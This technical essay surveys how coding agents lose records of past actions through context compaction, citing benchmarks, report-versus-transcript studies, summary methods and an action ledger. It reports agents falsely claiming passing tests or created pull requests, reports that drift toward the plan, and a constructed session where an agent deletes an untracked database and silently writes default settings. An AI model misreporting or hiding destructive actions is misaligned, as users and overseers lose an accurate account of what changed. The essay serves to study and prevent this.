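In *Evaluating Context Compression for AI Agents* (2025), the coding-agent company Factory used direct questions about real sessions to compare its own summarization method with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The test used over 36,000 messages from the sessions of users who had opted in. Factory compressed the history at several hundred points and asked four questions each time. The questions covered a specific fact, such as the original error message; which files the agent had modified and how; what to do next; and what the agent had decided earlier.

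GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 0 to 5 on six dimensions. "Artifact trail" is the dimension for keeping track of files.

| Dimension | Factory | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.04 | 3.74 | 3.43 |
| Context awareness | 4.01 | 3.56 | 3.64 |
| Artifact trail | 2.45 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| Completeness | 4.44 | 4.37 | 4.37 |
| Continuity | 3.80 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Instruction following | 4.99 | 4.95 | 4.92 |
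| Overall | 3.70 | 3.44 | 3.35 |

All three methods scored lowest on artifact trail, the dimension that covers tracking files. Factory compared its own product with competitors' and came first in every dimension, so its ranking needs independent confirmation. The low scores for tracking files are more credible, since Factory's own method did poorly there too. Factory concludes that tracking files probably needs something beyond a summary, such as a separate index.

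The judge graded every answer on all six dimensions, even when the question had nothing to do with files, so a score of 2.45 doesn't mean that the agent knew about half of its files. In Factory's sample of the judge's output, the judge took a point off an answer about an error message because it did not list every file examined. That deduction was for context awareness, but the same kind of deduction may have lowered artifact trail scores. On the questions about files, Factory's method scored 3.6 and OpenAI's scored 2.8.

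The judge also received the compressed history, but it got a reference answer only when one was available. Without a reference answer, it could hardly detect an error that an answer repeated from the summary. Scoring answers against the transcript avoids this problem. Factory also reports no runs with the full history for comparison.

The grading criteria cover files that the agent created or modified, along with details such as function names, but not files it deleted. A developer who borrows these questions should add a criterion for deleted files. Otherwise, an agent that has forgotten the deletion in call 23 could still get full marks.

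### Questions about recorded runs

*AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) asks models about runs that other agents had already completed. The real-world part of the benchmark has 2,496 questions about 208 runs, including web tasks, games and software engineering. People with experience in agent research wrote the questions, which are of four types, with twelve for each run.

| Type | What it asks about | Does it concern the agent's own actions? |
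|---|---|---|
| A: recall | The order and time of events | Some questions do, such as which actions the agent performed between steps 37 and 41 |
| B: causal inference | What an action required | Indirectly, such as whether the agent could drop an object at a given step |
| C: state updating | How the environment changed | Through effects, such as what the agent's inventory gained or lost |
| D: state abstraction | The run as a whole | Some do, such as which actions the agent performed and how often |

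Some of these examples come from a second, synthetic part of the benchmark that uses the same four types. One of them is a type D question whose correct answer includes 18 attempts to put an old lampshade on a table. Type A also contains questions that have little to do with remembering actions, such as which object went out of view after a move. Type C is closest to the problem at call 23, where the agent needs to know what its command changed.

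GPT-5.2 did best, with an average accuracy of 72%. It scored 77% on type A, 80% on B, 66% on C and 60% on D. Zhao and colleagues give results by type, so there is no separate score for questions about actions. GPT-5.2 is no longer current, and newer models may do better.

These scores come from models that could read the recorded run, shortened only where it didn't fit the context window. Two of the benchmark's memory systems are closer to compaction, because they read a run in chunks of 5,000 tokens and rewrite a short memory after each. With Qwen3-32B as the underlying model, they scored 12% and 26% on type A questions, compared with 61% when the same model had the run itself in its context. This suggests that repeated rewriting loses much of the sequence of events, at least with a model of that size.

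The tested model had not performed the actions itself, but this matters less than it would for a person because a language model has access to its past only through text. Still, the benchmark tests how well a model can read or store a record, not how an agent's summaries affect its own later work. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this gap by having one agent do new tasks with six different memory methods. The agent completed more tasks with the methods that gave better answers, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 in two environments. These correlations are based on only six methods, and an agent can complete a task and still cause damage.

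### Watching the next steps

Observing an agent's behaviour involves no prompting, so a developer can do it with old logs. The main difficulty is deciding which repeated commands to count, since some are reasonable. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) counts a command as a loop if the agent has already run the same text since its last edit, ignoring differences in spacing. It excludes commands that wait for or monitor something.

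The rule misses an action repeated in a different form, such as opening the same file with another command. *REMORY*, which adds a learned form of memory after the summary, also checks for repeated tool outputs, and this would catch some of these cases. It counts tool errors too, although errors have many causes besides forgetting.

To connect a repeat with compaction, the developer has to check whether a compaction happened between the first occurrence and the second. In nine of Saha's coding runs, agents reread the same content in 61 cases, but a compaction happened between the two reads in only 24 of them (39%). Three runs accounted for 55 of the 61 cases, while four runs had no rereads even though each had at least one compaction. An average over a few runs could therefore be too high or too low.

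Contradictions are harder to count automatically, but some follow a fixed pattern. A script that looks for new files with the same names as deleted ones would flag call 120. It would also flag build products that the agent deleted and then rebuilt, so someone would still have to check the results. The script would not flag `dev.db`, because the agent never tried to replace it.

### What final reports leave out

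*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) is the largest comparison of agents' reports with transcripts. It analysed SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding-agent sessions from real developers' work, with 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code produced 83% of the sessions. The researchers treated the agent's last message in a session as its report and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to split it into separate claims. They then matched the claims to entries in the log of tool calls, using fixed rules where a claim named a file or command and the model for most of the rest.

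Omission is the share of executed actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions)

Across the 5,115 sessions with a usable report and log, mean omission was 0.906, so the average report referred to about one action in eleven. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher.

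Recoverability measures how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A model read each report and listed the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. The researchers compared the number of actions of each type with the real log, again using F1 as the score. The mean score was 0.202 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure ignores which file an action affected, so a reader could recover that the agent ran a command at call 23 without learning that the command deleted a database.

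Both results depend heavily on length. The method matches each claim in a report to at most one action, so a sentence about renaming a function in twelve files counts as a reference to one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. With those numbers, omission can't fall below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, even if every claim is accurate. Recoverability has a similar limit, since a reader who correctly lists five of 59 actions scores only 0.16.

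A good report can omit most of an agent's actions. A report that covered every action would be as long as the log, which is too long to be useful. Most calls look something up or run a test, and the user needs only the result. In the constructed session, a report with four claims omits at least 136 of 140 actions, or 97%. Replacing a claim about passing tests with one about the deletion of `dev.db` would make the report far more useful but leave its omission score unchanged.

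The actions that most need mentioning are much rarer. Of the 355,942 actions, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a directory and its contents or overwriting the history of a shared repository. They averaged about one per five sessions, so even a four-sentence report has room for them. A developer could calculate omission for these actions alone, and a high value would then indicate a real fault. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't report how many of the 1,148 commands the agents mentioned.

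The pattern is a rough filter because it matches the text of commands. It includes harmless deletions of temporary directories and can miss a script that overwrites a database. Call 23 was dangerous because of two files in the directory, and the text of the command doesn't show that they were there.

### Reports that drift toward the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also examined whether reports describe what an agent did or what it had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types. Their "repair" score is positive when the report's sequence is closer to the plan's than to the log's, and negative when it is closer to the log's.

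Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file and edits it twice but never runs the tests. It then reports an edit and a test run. Both reported steps appear in the plan but only one appears in the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The median score was zero across the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, so reports in general favoured neither the plan nor the agent's actions. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan (rank correlation 0.55).

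Part of that correlation is built into the measure. The score can be positive only if the agent leaves its plan, because when every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any part of the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The researchers took the lengths of the sequences into account, but that doesn't remove this effect. It's unclear how much of the drift would remain without it.

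Compaction may add to this drift, because a plan is often shorter and easier to keep than the details of what happened. A report based on the phrase "cleaned the build directory" would present what the agent intended as what happened.

### The missing figure for false claims

The study can't provide a rate of false recall because the closest measure failed validation. A model judged whether the log supported the claims that the rules couldn't settle. The researchers checked 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with it on only 56%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model considered 67% of the claims supported, while the researchers considered only 36% supported.

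The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's figure of 35.3% unsupported claims, which they regard as a lower bound because the model was lenient. The omission measure also uses some of the model's matches, and too much leniency there would make reports look more complete than they are. The human figure can't replace the model's because the sample was chosen to cover each kind of verdict and wasn't representative of all claims.

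In one rejected claim, an agent wrote that all tests passed when it had only searched through test files. In another, an agent announced that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge code, but its log contained no such command. These might be false memories, or the agents might have stated the expected outcome without checking. Comparing the report with the log can't show which happened, which is another reason to question the agent afterwards.

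The study also did not isolate the effect of compaction. SWE-chat includes sessions with compactions, and *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* used 44 of them to check whether summaries kept the users' instructions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did not separate such sessions from the rest, so their figures describe agents' reports in general. Long sessions are more likely to be compacted, and they also have higher omission simply because they contain more actions, so separating the compacted sessions would not be enough. A fair comparison would need sessions with similar numbers of actions, or copies of the same session in which the agent writes its report with and without compaction.

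## Writing compaction summaries that keep the actions

The compaction at call 90 removed the names of both deleted files from the agent's context. A harness designer can prevent such a loss by deciding what the summary must contain, what the harness copies word for word, when compaction happens, how to check the result, and whether the agent can go back to the original history.

### What current prompts ask for

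The prompt for writing the summary is the easiest part of compaction to change. Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 such prompts in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, taking them from the official code or documentation of agent systems, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenClaw. Claude Code is missing because Anthropic doesn't publish its prompt. They recorded which of four kinds of content each prompt requests. The counts below include weaker forms of a request.

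| Content | Prompts that request it (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Facts: observed state and results | 23 |
| The user's goals or constraints | 20 |
| Decisions made | 18 |
| Next steps or pending work | 17 |

The survey has no category for a list of changes the agent made, so it doesn't show how many prompts request one. If such a request would count as a request for facts, fewer than 23 prompts include it, because 23 request facts and one of those, OpenClaw's, has no section for changes.

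Min and Chen reprint that prompt in full. It requires five headings: decisions, open to-dos, constraints and rules, pending user requests, and exact identifiers. Its only mention of completed requests is an instruction to leave them out of the pending ones. The names `settings.local` and `dev.db` could survive under exact identifiers, which include file names, but the agent can't learn from a bare name that it deleted the file. From the second compaction on, the prompt also includes an instruction to prune stale details, and the model may well treat the name of a deleted file as stale.

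The research prompt used in *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to preserving side effects. It asks for completed actions, along with the goal, important observations, unresolved errors, the current state and plausible next steps. But "cleaned the build directory" would satisfy the request for completed actions without saying what changed, so a prompt meant to preserve side effects has to ask for them explicitly.

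It makes sense for prompts to concentrate on the remaining work, because the summary exists to help the agent finish its task, and a coding agent can usually read its past edits from the files. Every extra field also takes space from the others or makes the summary longer. The field for changes can therefore be limited to everything the agent deleted, overwrote or moved, with names taken from the tool output, and whether a copy exists.

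### Call 23 rewritten

With that field, the summary at call 90 could contain this entry in place of "cleaned the build directory":

```
Changes made
- Call 23: git clean -fdx deleted the build products and two
  ignored files, settings.local and dev.db. Git has no copy of
  either file.
```

The entry takes about 35 tokens and the old phrase about 5, so recording the deletion adds roughly 30 tokens, less than half a percent of the 8,000-token summary. The exact count depends on the model's tokenizer.

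Recording every change would take up more of the summary. If 25 of the first 90 calls changed something, 25 entries of this length would take almost 900 tokens, or about 11% of the summary, and later compactions would add more. Most of those entries would describe edits to tracked files, which the agent can look up in Git. Irreversible changes would need far fewer entries, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found only about one irreversible command per five sessions.

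The entry also groups the build products instead of listing them, since a clean build may remove thousands of files. When grouping them, the summarizer could repeat the original mistake of counting `dev.db` as a build product. A stricter rule is to name every deleted file outside the build directory, so that the summarizer doesn't have to judge which files can be rebuilt.

At call 120, an agent with this summary has the explanation for the missing settings in its context. It can tell the user what happened before it writes a replacement, although it still can't restore the database.

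### What to copy word for word

Copying text avoids distortion because the summarizing model can't misdescribe two ignored files as part of the build directory. Harnesses already copy some of the context. In Min and Chen's tests, the harness kept the original instruction and the latest interaction unchanged, and the one in *CompactionRL* normally keeps the last two interactions. These rules preserve the task and the most recent work, but not a command from 67 calls earlier.

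After the model writes the summary, OpenClaw's code also searches the last ten summarized messages for identifiers missing from the summary and adds up to 12 of them. It then checks that the summary contains all five headings and the identifiers. If the check fails, the model gets a second attempt. If that fails too, OpenClaw cancels the compaction and keeps the full history.

A designer could use the same mechanism for deletions. The code would search for commands that delete or overwrite files and copy each command with the file names from its output. It would have to search the whole history, because call 23 is more than ten messages back. It would also need a limit for long outputs, and it would miss a script that deletes files without printing anything.

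### When to compact

Compacting at a low token threshold keeps the context short, which limits context rot and reduces the number of tokens processed at each step. But it also means compacting more often, and each compaction can lose the record of an action. According to *Slipstream* (Chen et al.), Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones.

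In their own tests of ordinary compaction on coding tasks, no single threshold was best for every model. Seed-OSS-36B solved 29.6% of the tasks when the harness compacted at 4,000 tokens and 38.0% when it compacted at 8,000. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B dropped from 23.4% to 20.4% with the same change.

A token count also ignores what the agent is doing at that moment. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, let the model choose, using a method called SelfCompact:

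1. At fixed intervals, the harness adds a short rubric to the context and asks the model whether to compact.
2. The model checks the rubric's conditions against its history and quotes evidence for them. It should compact when it has finished a sub-task or is converging on an answer, and continue when it is stuck or in the middle of a derivation.
3. If the model chooses to continue, the harness removes the question and the answer. If it chooses to compact, the same model writes a summary that replaces the history.

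They tested the method on competition mathematics and web search. The table shows average accuracy on three search benchmarks, with the cost per question in brackets.

| Method | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 36.6% ($0.13) | 54.6% ($0.19) | 48.9% ($0.25) |
| Compaction at 30% of the window | 41.5% ($0.05) | 59.3% ($0.06) | 54.7% ($0.14) |
| SelfCompact | 46.4% ($0.07) | 63.9% ($0.08) | 59.2% ($0.13) |

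The rubric matters more than letting the model choose when to compact. When GLM-4.7-Flash could compact at any point but had no rubric, its accuracy was 41.0%, about the same as with the fixed threshold. The study covered only open-weight models, and stronger models may need less guidance.

The evaluation included no coding tasks, so the benefit for a session like the constructed one is uncertain. The idea does suit call 23, because a fresh build is a natural sub-task. If the agent had compacted soon after finishing the build, the two file names would have been among the latest lines in the context. The next compaction would then have had to keep the entry too. A designer could extend the rubric to require that the agent list a sub-task's effects before it compacts.

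### Removing pieces instead of summarizing

Another option is to write no summary and remove parts of the history instead. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, describe such a scheme, called Context Window Lifecycle. It relies on labels that the agent adds as it works:

1. The agent marks the start and end of each stretch of work, called an episode, and labels it as exploration or action. An exploration episode gathers information, while an action episode changes something.
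2. When it starts an action episode, the agent names the exploration episodes it relies on. When it ends an exploration episode, it writes a short description of what it learned.
3. When the context exceeds its budget, a fixed algorithm selects the oldest completed action episode. If there are none left, it selects the oldest exploration episode that no remaining action depends on.
4. The algorithm strips the episode in stages, starting with bulky output such as search results and continuing with file reads and commands. (In exploration episodes, the model's reasoning goes first.) It stops as soon as the context fits, and if stripping isn't enough, it removes the whole episode. An exploration episode leaves its description behind.

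The user's messages always stay. Because no model rewrites anything, the algorithm can't introduce a false statement, and removal takes almost no computation. But the agent has to label its work correctly, and each removal changes the earlier part of the prompt, which can force the provider to reprocess text it had cached.

Semenov and Dorofeev had GPT-5.4 work through entire benchmarks in one session with a budget of 80,000 tokens, and compared this with a fresh session for every task. Accuracy was about equal on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks (68.3% and 68.4%), and within three points on three other benchmarks. The long session therefore did little harm, but the tasks were independent of each other, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent keeps information that later tasks depend on.

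A smaller comparison used related tasks in three real code projects, with one run for each method. The new scheme cost 23% less than ordinary compaction. On the Linux kernel tasks, it kept details from the first task that the second one needed, while the agent with ordinary compaction had to look for them again. Both agents had trouble with the last task, and the one using the new scheme got stuck in a loop until a person helped.

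The order of removal is the worst possible for call 23, because the algorithm removes action episodes first. It does so because their effects persist in the environment, where the agent can inspect them. That is true of an edited source file but not of a deleted file that Git never tracked. The scheme also doesn't allow a description at the end of an action episode, so removing the episode removes the phrase "cleaned the build directory" too. The harness in these tests added the current `git status` output to every prompt, but that wouldn't reveal the loss either.

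Much of this would be fixed if the agent wrote one line about irreversible effects at the end of each action episode and the algorithm kept that line. The line would be about as long as the rewritten entry above.

### Removing claims without a source

A summary can also contain things that never happened or that nobody asked for. Min and Chen studied this by running OpenClaw's compaction on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps. They examined 26,881 entries in 667 summaries and found that 17.9% had no source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. The share was 3.4% for exact identifiers and 67.7% for open to-dos. These figures are upper bounds, because the model that judged the entries tended to miss sources.

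Their method, Source-Judged Compaction, removes such entries:

1. The usual model writes a summary in the usual format.
2. The harness splits it into entries and searches the tool outputs for passages related to each one.
3. A judge model receives the entries, these passages, the previous summary and the latest interaction. For each entry it estimates the probability that some of the information came from a tool output or the previous summary.
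4. The harness deletes every entry with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged. It repeats this at each compaction because the summarizer keeps writing new unsupported entries.

In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, "except I did not meditate today". The summary recorded this as a decision to omit meditation. In two of three runs, the agent then deleted the meditation line instead of changing its value to "no", and failed the task. When the judge removed that decision from the summary, the agent went back to the original instruction and succeeded in all three runs.

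The next table shows the percentage of tasks the agent solved in all three runs. OfficeBench consists of office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email.

| Benchmark and model | No compaction | OpenClaw's summary | After removal of unsupported entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6 | 64.3 | 73.2 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8 | 55.4 | 62.5 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8 | 68.4 | 73.7 |
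| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6 | 74.7 | 76.8 |

The method improved reliability in all four settings, and the judge cost less than $2 per 1,000 tasks. But the method depends on a suitable judge. When the summarizing model judged its own entries, results were worse than with the unfiltered summary in three of the four settings. The researchers also forced compaction at only 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, far earlier than most deployed harnesses do.

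In a labelled sample of decisions and to-dos, entries supported by a source were correct only slightly more often than unsupported ones (92.2% versus 90.6%). The judge recognized only 64.2% of the supported entries as supported, so the filter discards many of them. The filter is safest when the original instruction stays in the context and the agent can reread it, as in these benchmarks.

The filter would not help with the constructed session. It can only delete entries, so it can't add the missing file names. It would probably also keep "cleaned the build directory", because the command's output listed build products and the judge checks only whether an entry contains some information from an output.

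The filter could even remove a true record of a deletion, because it doesn't count the agent's own commands as sources. This rule has a reason, since a command shows what the agent tried to do and the output shows what happened. But `rm dev.db` normally prints nothing, so the entry "deleted `dev.db`" would have no source unless some later output mentioned the missing file. Min and Chen don't test this case. A harness that combines the filter with a list of changes should therefore exempt that list, or give the judge the commands that ran without an error.

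### Checking the summary against the next steps

Missing information needs a different check. Omissions account for about 90% of the compaction failures that Chen and colleagues observed, and a summary with an omission may contain no false statement for a judge to find. Slipstream, their system, looks for information that the agent turns out to need:

1. When the context reaches the threshold, one model writes the summary while the agent carries on with the full history.
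2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps. The average was 2.1 in web search and 3.7 in coding.
3. A judge compares the summary with these steps. It gives one score out of 10 for whether the summary supports the same plan and another for whether it contains the facts that the steps rely on.
4. If the average is at least 7, the harness adopts the summary and appends the new steps. Otherwise it repairs the summary using the judge's diagnosis, and if the repair fails, it falls back on ordinary compaction.

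The extra steps are useful evidence because the summary hasn't influenced them, as it would under ordinary compaction.

Agents using Slipstream solved 2.6 to 8.8 percentage points more of the coding tasks than agents using ordinary compaction, and 1.3 to 4.6 points more of the search tasks. Slipstream also reduced total running time by 11 to 40%, since the agent didn't have to wait for the summary. Summarizing in parallel with the agent's work but without the judge saved time but hardly changed accuracy, so the judge explains most of the accuracy gain. It rejected at most 8.5% of the summaries. The tests used two fairly small open models and, in coding, compaction thresholds of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens.

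The window of a few steps is long enough to catch most errors that affect the work. In coding, 88% of them first appeared within three steps and 96% within six. The error from call 90 would take longer to appear, because the tests don't fail until call 120. The agent has no use for `settings.local` at calls 91 to 94, so a summary without it gets a good score. No later step needs `dev.db`, so a longer window wouldn't catch its omission.

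The judge also isn't given the original history. It can detect that a step relies on a missing fact, but not a deletion that neither the summary nor the steps mention, so a check for actions has to start from the transcript. Before adopting the summary, the harness could extract the names of deleted files from the stored tool outputs and search the summary for each one, or it could test the summary with direct questions about past actions. A name search takes little compute and would have rejected the summary at call 90. It would pass a summary that named `dev.db` without mentioning its deletion, so the entry still needs checking.

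### Keeping the original within reach

A poor summary does less damage if the agent can search the transcript after compaction. Harnesses commonly store the transcript anyway, so this needs no extra storage. The summary could include the transcript's location and an instruction to search it before recreating a missing file. At call 120, that search would find call 23.

Each search takes time and puts old text back into the context. A common file's name may appear hundreds of times in a long log, which makes the right entry hard to find. Chen and colleagues note that retrieval can be unreliable when stored fragments resemble each other. Call numbers reduce this problem because the agent can use a reference such as "call 23" to open exactly one record.

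With the log available, the summary could be shorter. "Call 23: ran `git clean -fdx`" leaves out the names of the deleted files, but the agent can use the call number to find them in the log. It will look only if it suspects that the command is relevant. Including "two ignored files, `settings.local` and `dev.db`" gives it a reason to suspect that, so the extra tokens are justified even when the agent can search the full record.

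Agents can also retrieve information from the environment. When Semenov and Dorofeev cut their token budget to around 50,000, accuracy held up, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent explored the same code again. The extra time is acceptable when the code still exists, but once a file has been deleted, the agent can find out about it only from the transcript.

### What training rewards

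Developers can also train a model to write better summaries. In *CompactionRL*, Li and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes the choices that led to a high reward more likely. The same model does the work and writes the summaries. The reward at the end of a run depends on whether the model solved the task, and it is used to train both the summaries and the actions.

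A summary written early in a run has a less certain influence on the outcome than one written near the end. The method therefore multiplies the training signal for each part of the run by

(γλ)ᴺ

where N is the number of trained tokens that come after that part, γ is set to 1, and λ is slightly below 1. With λ = 0.99998, for example, a summary followed by 20,000 tokens would get about 67% of the full signal.

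The training raised GLM-4.5-Air's success rate with compaction from 59.8% to 66.4% on 200 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training the actions but not the summaries gave success rates of 64.5% and 21.7%. Training the summaries also made them longer and more detailed.

Li and colleagues gave no separate reward for summary quality because a hand-made measure might not reflect which details are useful. That is sensible for finishing tasks, but it means a summary earns no credit for mentioning a deletion that doesn't affect the result. The constructed session ends with passing tests, so it would get the full reward, and training would make summaries like "cleaned the build directory" more likely. This is an inference from the reward, since the reported results measure task success and not the recall of side effects.

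Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal. Their principle is that a good summary should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged. After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary. For each token it writes, the method compares the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens in two cases, with the summary and with the original history. The total difference is the distortion:

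distortion = Σ D( p(next token | summary) ‖ p(next token | original history) )

The sum covers all the tokens the agent writes until the next compaction or the end of the run. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Summaries that cause less distortion get a higher reward. Training also moves the agent's later actions toward what it would have done with the full history. With the small model Qwen3.5-4B, this method scored 4.6 points higher on a search benchmark and 4.3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified than training on task success alone.

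This reward could give a summary some credit for keeping call 23. In the constructed session, call 120 comes after the compaction. A model that can see the deletion in the full history might assign a low probability to silently writing default settings, and that difference would lower the summary's reward. This requires the model to pick out two names in 160,000 tokens. If it misses them, it behaves the same with the full history as with the summary, and the summary isn't penalised.

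`dev.db` would matter only if the agent mentioned it in its final report. In the coding tasks used for *RECAP*, the agent ends its run with a command that takes no message, so training does little to reward an accurate report. This is an inference from the training setup, as with *CompactionRL*.

A developer who wants a model to remember side effects would have to include them in the reward. One way is to put file deletions in the training tasks and give credit when the summary names them correctly. The reward should also penalize summaries that report deletions that never happened, or the model could learn to list every file it has seen as deleted.

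## Building an action ledger outside the model

A model selects which past actions to keep in a summary, however well it is prompted or trained. An action ledger keeps a record of actions that change something, whatever the summary omits, because the harness stores the ledger outside the context, where compaction can't shorten it. The developer has to decide which calls to record, who writes each entry, what it contains, how to correct it and when the model sees it.

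### Which calls get an entry

The ledger records every call to a tool that edits files and omits calls to tools that only read or search. Shell commands are harder to classify because the same tool runs both `ls`, which only lists files, and `git clean -fdx`, which deletes untracked files. Matching the text of commands, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did, misses a script that overwrites a database.

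*L3M* (Eisenach, George et al., 2026) describes an open-source harness from Amazon in which each tool declares the kinds of effect it can have, and each kind of effect has an undo class.

| Undo class | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The action changes nothing | Reading a file |
| Reversible | The harness can restore what was there | Writing a file in the agent's own folders |
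| Agent-reversible | The harness can restore the agent's own state, but others may already have seen the effect | Making a local Git commit |
| Irreversible | The harness can't undo the action | Running a shell command, or pushing commits to a remote repository |

Each tool is classified by its least reversible effect, so the shell tool counts as irreversible even when it runs `ls`. That is a sensible default for permissions, but a ledger based on it would contain every shell call, and shell calls made up 25.1% of all tool calls in L3M's tests.

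A ledger can be more exact than a permission check because the harness writes the entry after the call, when it can check what changed. A workable rule is to record a shell command if the file listings before and after it differ, or if the command could have reached the network. This rule records call 23 but not `ls`. Comparing paths, sizes and modification times is much faster than reading every file, and it misses only the rare change that leaves all three the same.

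Running tests also creates caches and log files, which a developer will want to leave out. The exclusions should name specific directories. Excluding everything on Git's ignore list would be simpler, but it would also leave out `settings.local` and `dev.db`.

### Who writes it, and where

The harness runs every call, so it has the exact command and output and doesn't depend on the model's memory. It can also take measurements that never enter the context. In L3M, only the harness can write the full record of a session, called the Log. It contains the messages, tool calls, results and permission changes, each numbered and timestamped.

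The ledger also needs a safe location. If the harness kept it as an ignored file in the project directory, call 23 would delete it along with the database. L3M stores its Log in a separate Git repository that the agent's ordinary tools can't write to, although an agent with an unrestricted shell still could. Hiding the file isn't enough, because Saha's agent found and searched the harness's stored session files.

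### The entry for call 23

The file sizes and counts in this entry are invented, like the rest of the session.

```
entry:      6
call:       23, 10:14:07, main agent
command:    git clean -fdx
target:     /work/app (project directory)
effect:     deleted build/ (1,202 files, full list in paths-23)
            deleted settings.local (412 bytes)
            deleted dev.db (3.1 MB)
            measured from file listings before and after the call
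reversible: build/ yes, listed as build output
            settings.local no, no copy in Git or in saved files
            dev.db no, no copy in Git or in saved files
undo:       run the build again; none for the other two
requested:  user message 1 (change the application, get the tests
            to pass); no approval for this command
```

The harness can fill in the reversibility field without any judgment. It checks whether Git or its own store of saved files has a copy with the same content, and it reads the list of build directories from the developer's settings.

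Undoing an action usually requires preparation before the action. Before one of L3M's file tools overwrites a file, the harness saves the old content in Git's storage, where it stays until Git's routine clean-up removes it. Eisenach and colleagues prove that restoring a saved file gives back the original, assuming Git returns what it stored. The guarantee doesn't extend to shell commands, so it wouldn't have helped with call 23. Copying the project's ignored files before a risky command would have saved a 3 MB database with little overhead. Such copies can contain passwords, so they need the same protection as the originals.

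The last field is the hardest because the harness can't determine whether the user wanted a side effect. It can record which message the agent was working on and whether the user approved the command. Ding and colleagues argue that an agent's commitments in the outside world must stay traceable to whatever authorized them, and this field provides that link. If the user approved the command, the entry should include the text of the approval prompt, because someone who clicked "yes" on `git clean -fdx` may not have known that it would delete a database.

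### Why the command alone is too little

`git clean -fdx` deletes whatever Git isn't tracking in the directory when it runs. The command can be harmless in one project and delete a database in another, and someone who later finds it in a log can't tell which happened. Commands with variables are even harder to interpret. `rm -rf "$OUT"/*` clears the build output if `OUT` contains the name of the build directory, but starts deleting from the root of the file system if `OUT` is empty. In both cases, a list of the removed paths shows what was deleted.

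Robots have the same problem, since a gripper can close on a coin and still leave it on the table. *SEEK* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot an "action-effect bank". For each action, including failed attempts, the bank stores the command the robot actually executed and the robot's measured state before and after. When a measurement is unavailable, the system records it as missing instead of filling it in from the command.

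A ledger should follow the same rule. If the second file listing fails, the entry should be "effect not measured". Writing "deleted the build directory" because the command was meant to do that would repeat the summary's mistake in a record that people have more reason to trust.

Guan and colleagues tested SEEK on 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Its average score was 54.4 with the knowledge kept from ten earlier attempts at each task, and 27.0 without it. That knowledge includes programs that the model revises using the records, so the difference reflects the combined effect of the programs and the records. The robot uses the records to improve its next attempt, which is a different goal from reporting accurately on the last one.

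### Adding entries and never changing them

If the user restores `dev.db` from a backup after call 130, the harness should add an entry for the restoration and leave the one for call 23 as it is. Software engineers call this approach event sourcing. The program stores every change in order and computes the current state by replaying the changes from the beginning. For `settings.local`, the replay looks like this:

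| Entry | Event | State after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | The first file listing includes the file | The user's settings |
| Call 23 | The agent deletes it | No file |
| Call 120 | The agent creates it | Default settings written by the agent |

The replay shows that the settings file present at call 140 isn't the user's. It would also have shown whether the file had ever existed, which the agent got wrong at call 120.

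*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an agent system built on event sourcing. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, a time, the name of its producer and a pointer to the event that caused it. The last two fields are also useful in an action ledger, because the producer's name separates the agent's actions from the user's and the pointer connects each action to its trigger.

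A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so ActiveGraph stores every model and tool response and reuses it to make replays exact. Replaying call 23 would return the recorded output without deleting anything. It also couldn't restore `dev.db`, because the log contains the file's name but not its contents.

Nakajima demonstrates ActiveGraph with an example run that researches three companies for an investor. The run makes 103 model calls and 48 tool calls and produces 671 events, and a reader can trace a claim in the resulting memos back to the model call that produced it. The example, which uses prerecorded responses, shows that the log is complete enough to rebuild the run exactly, but Nakajima doesn't claim that ActiveGraph helps agents complete more tasks. He also suggests, only as a possibility, that an agent could improve itself by trying out a change on a copy of an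 earlier run. Replaying a long log is slow, and ActiveGraph can't yet start from a saved intermediate state.

L3M applies the same principle to the context, which the harness computes from the Log. After a compaction, a summary replaces the older messages in the context, but the messages stay in the Log. Going back to an earlier point adds a marker to the Log without removing anything.

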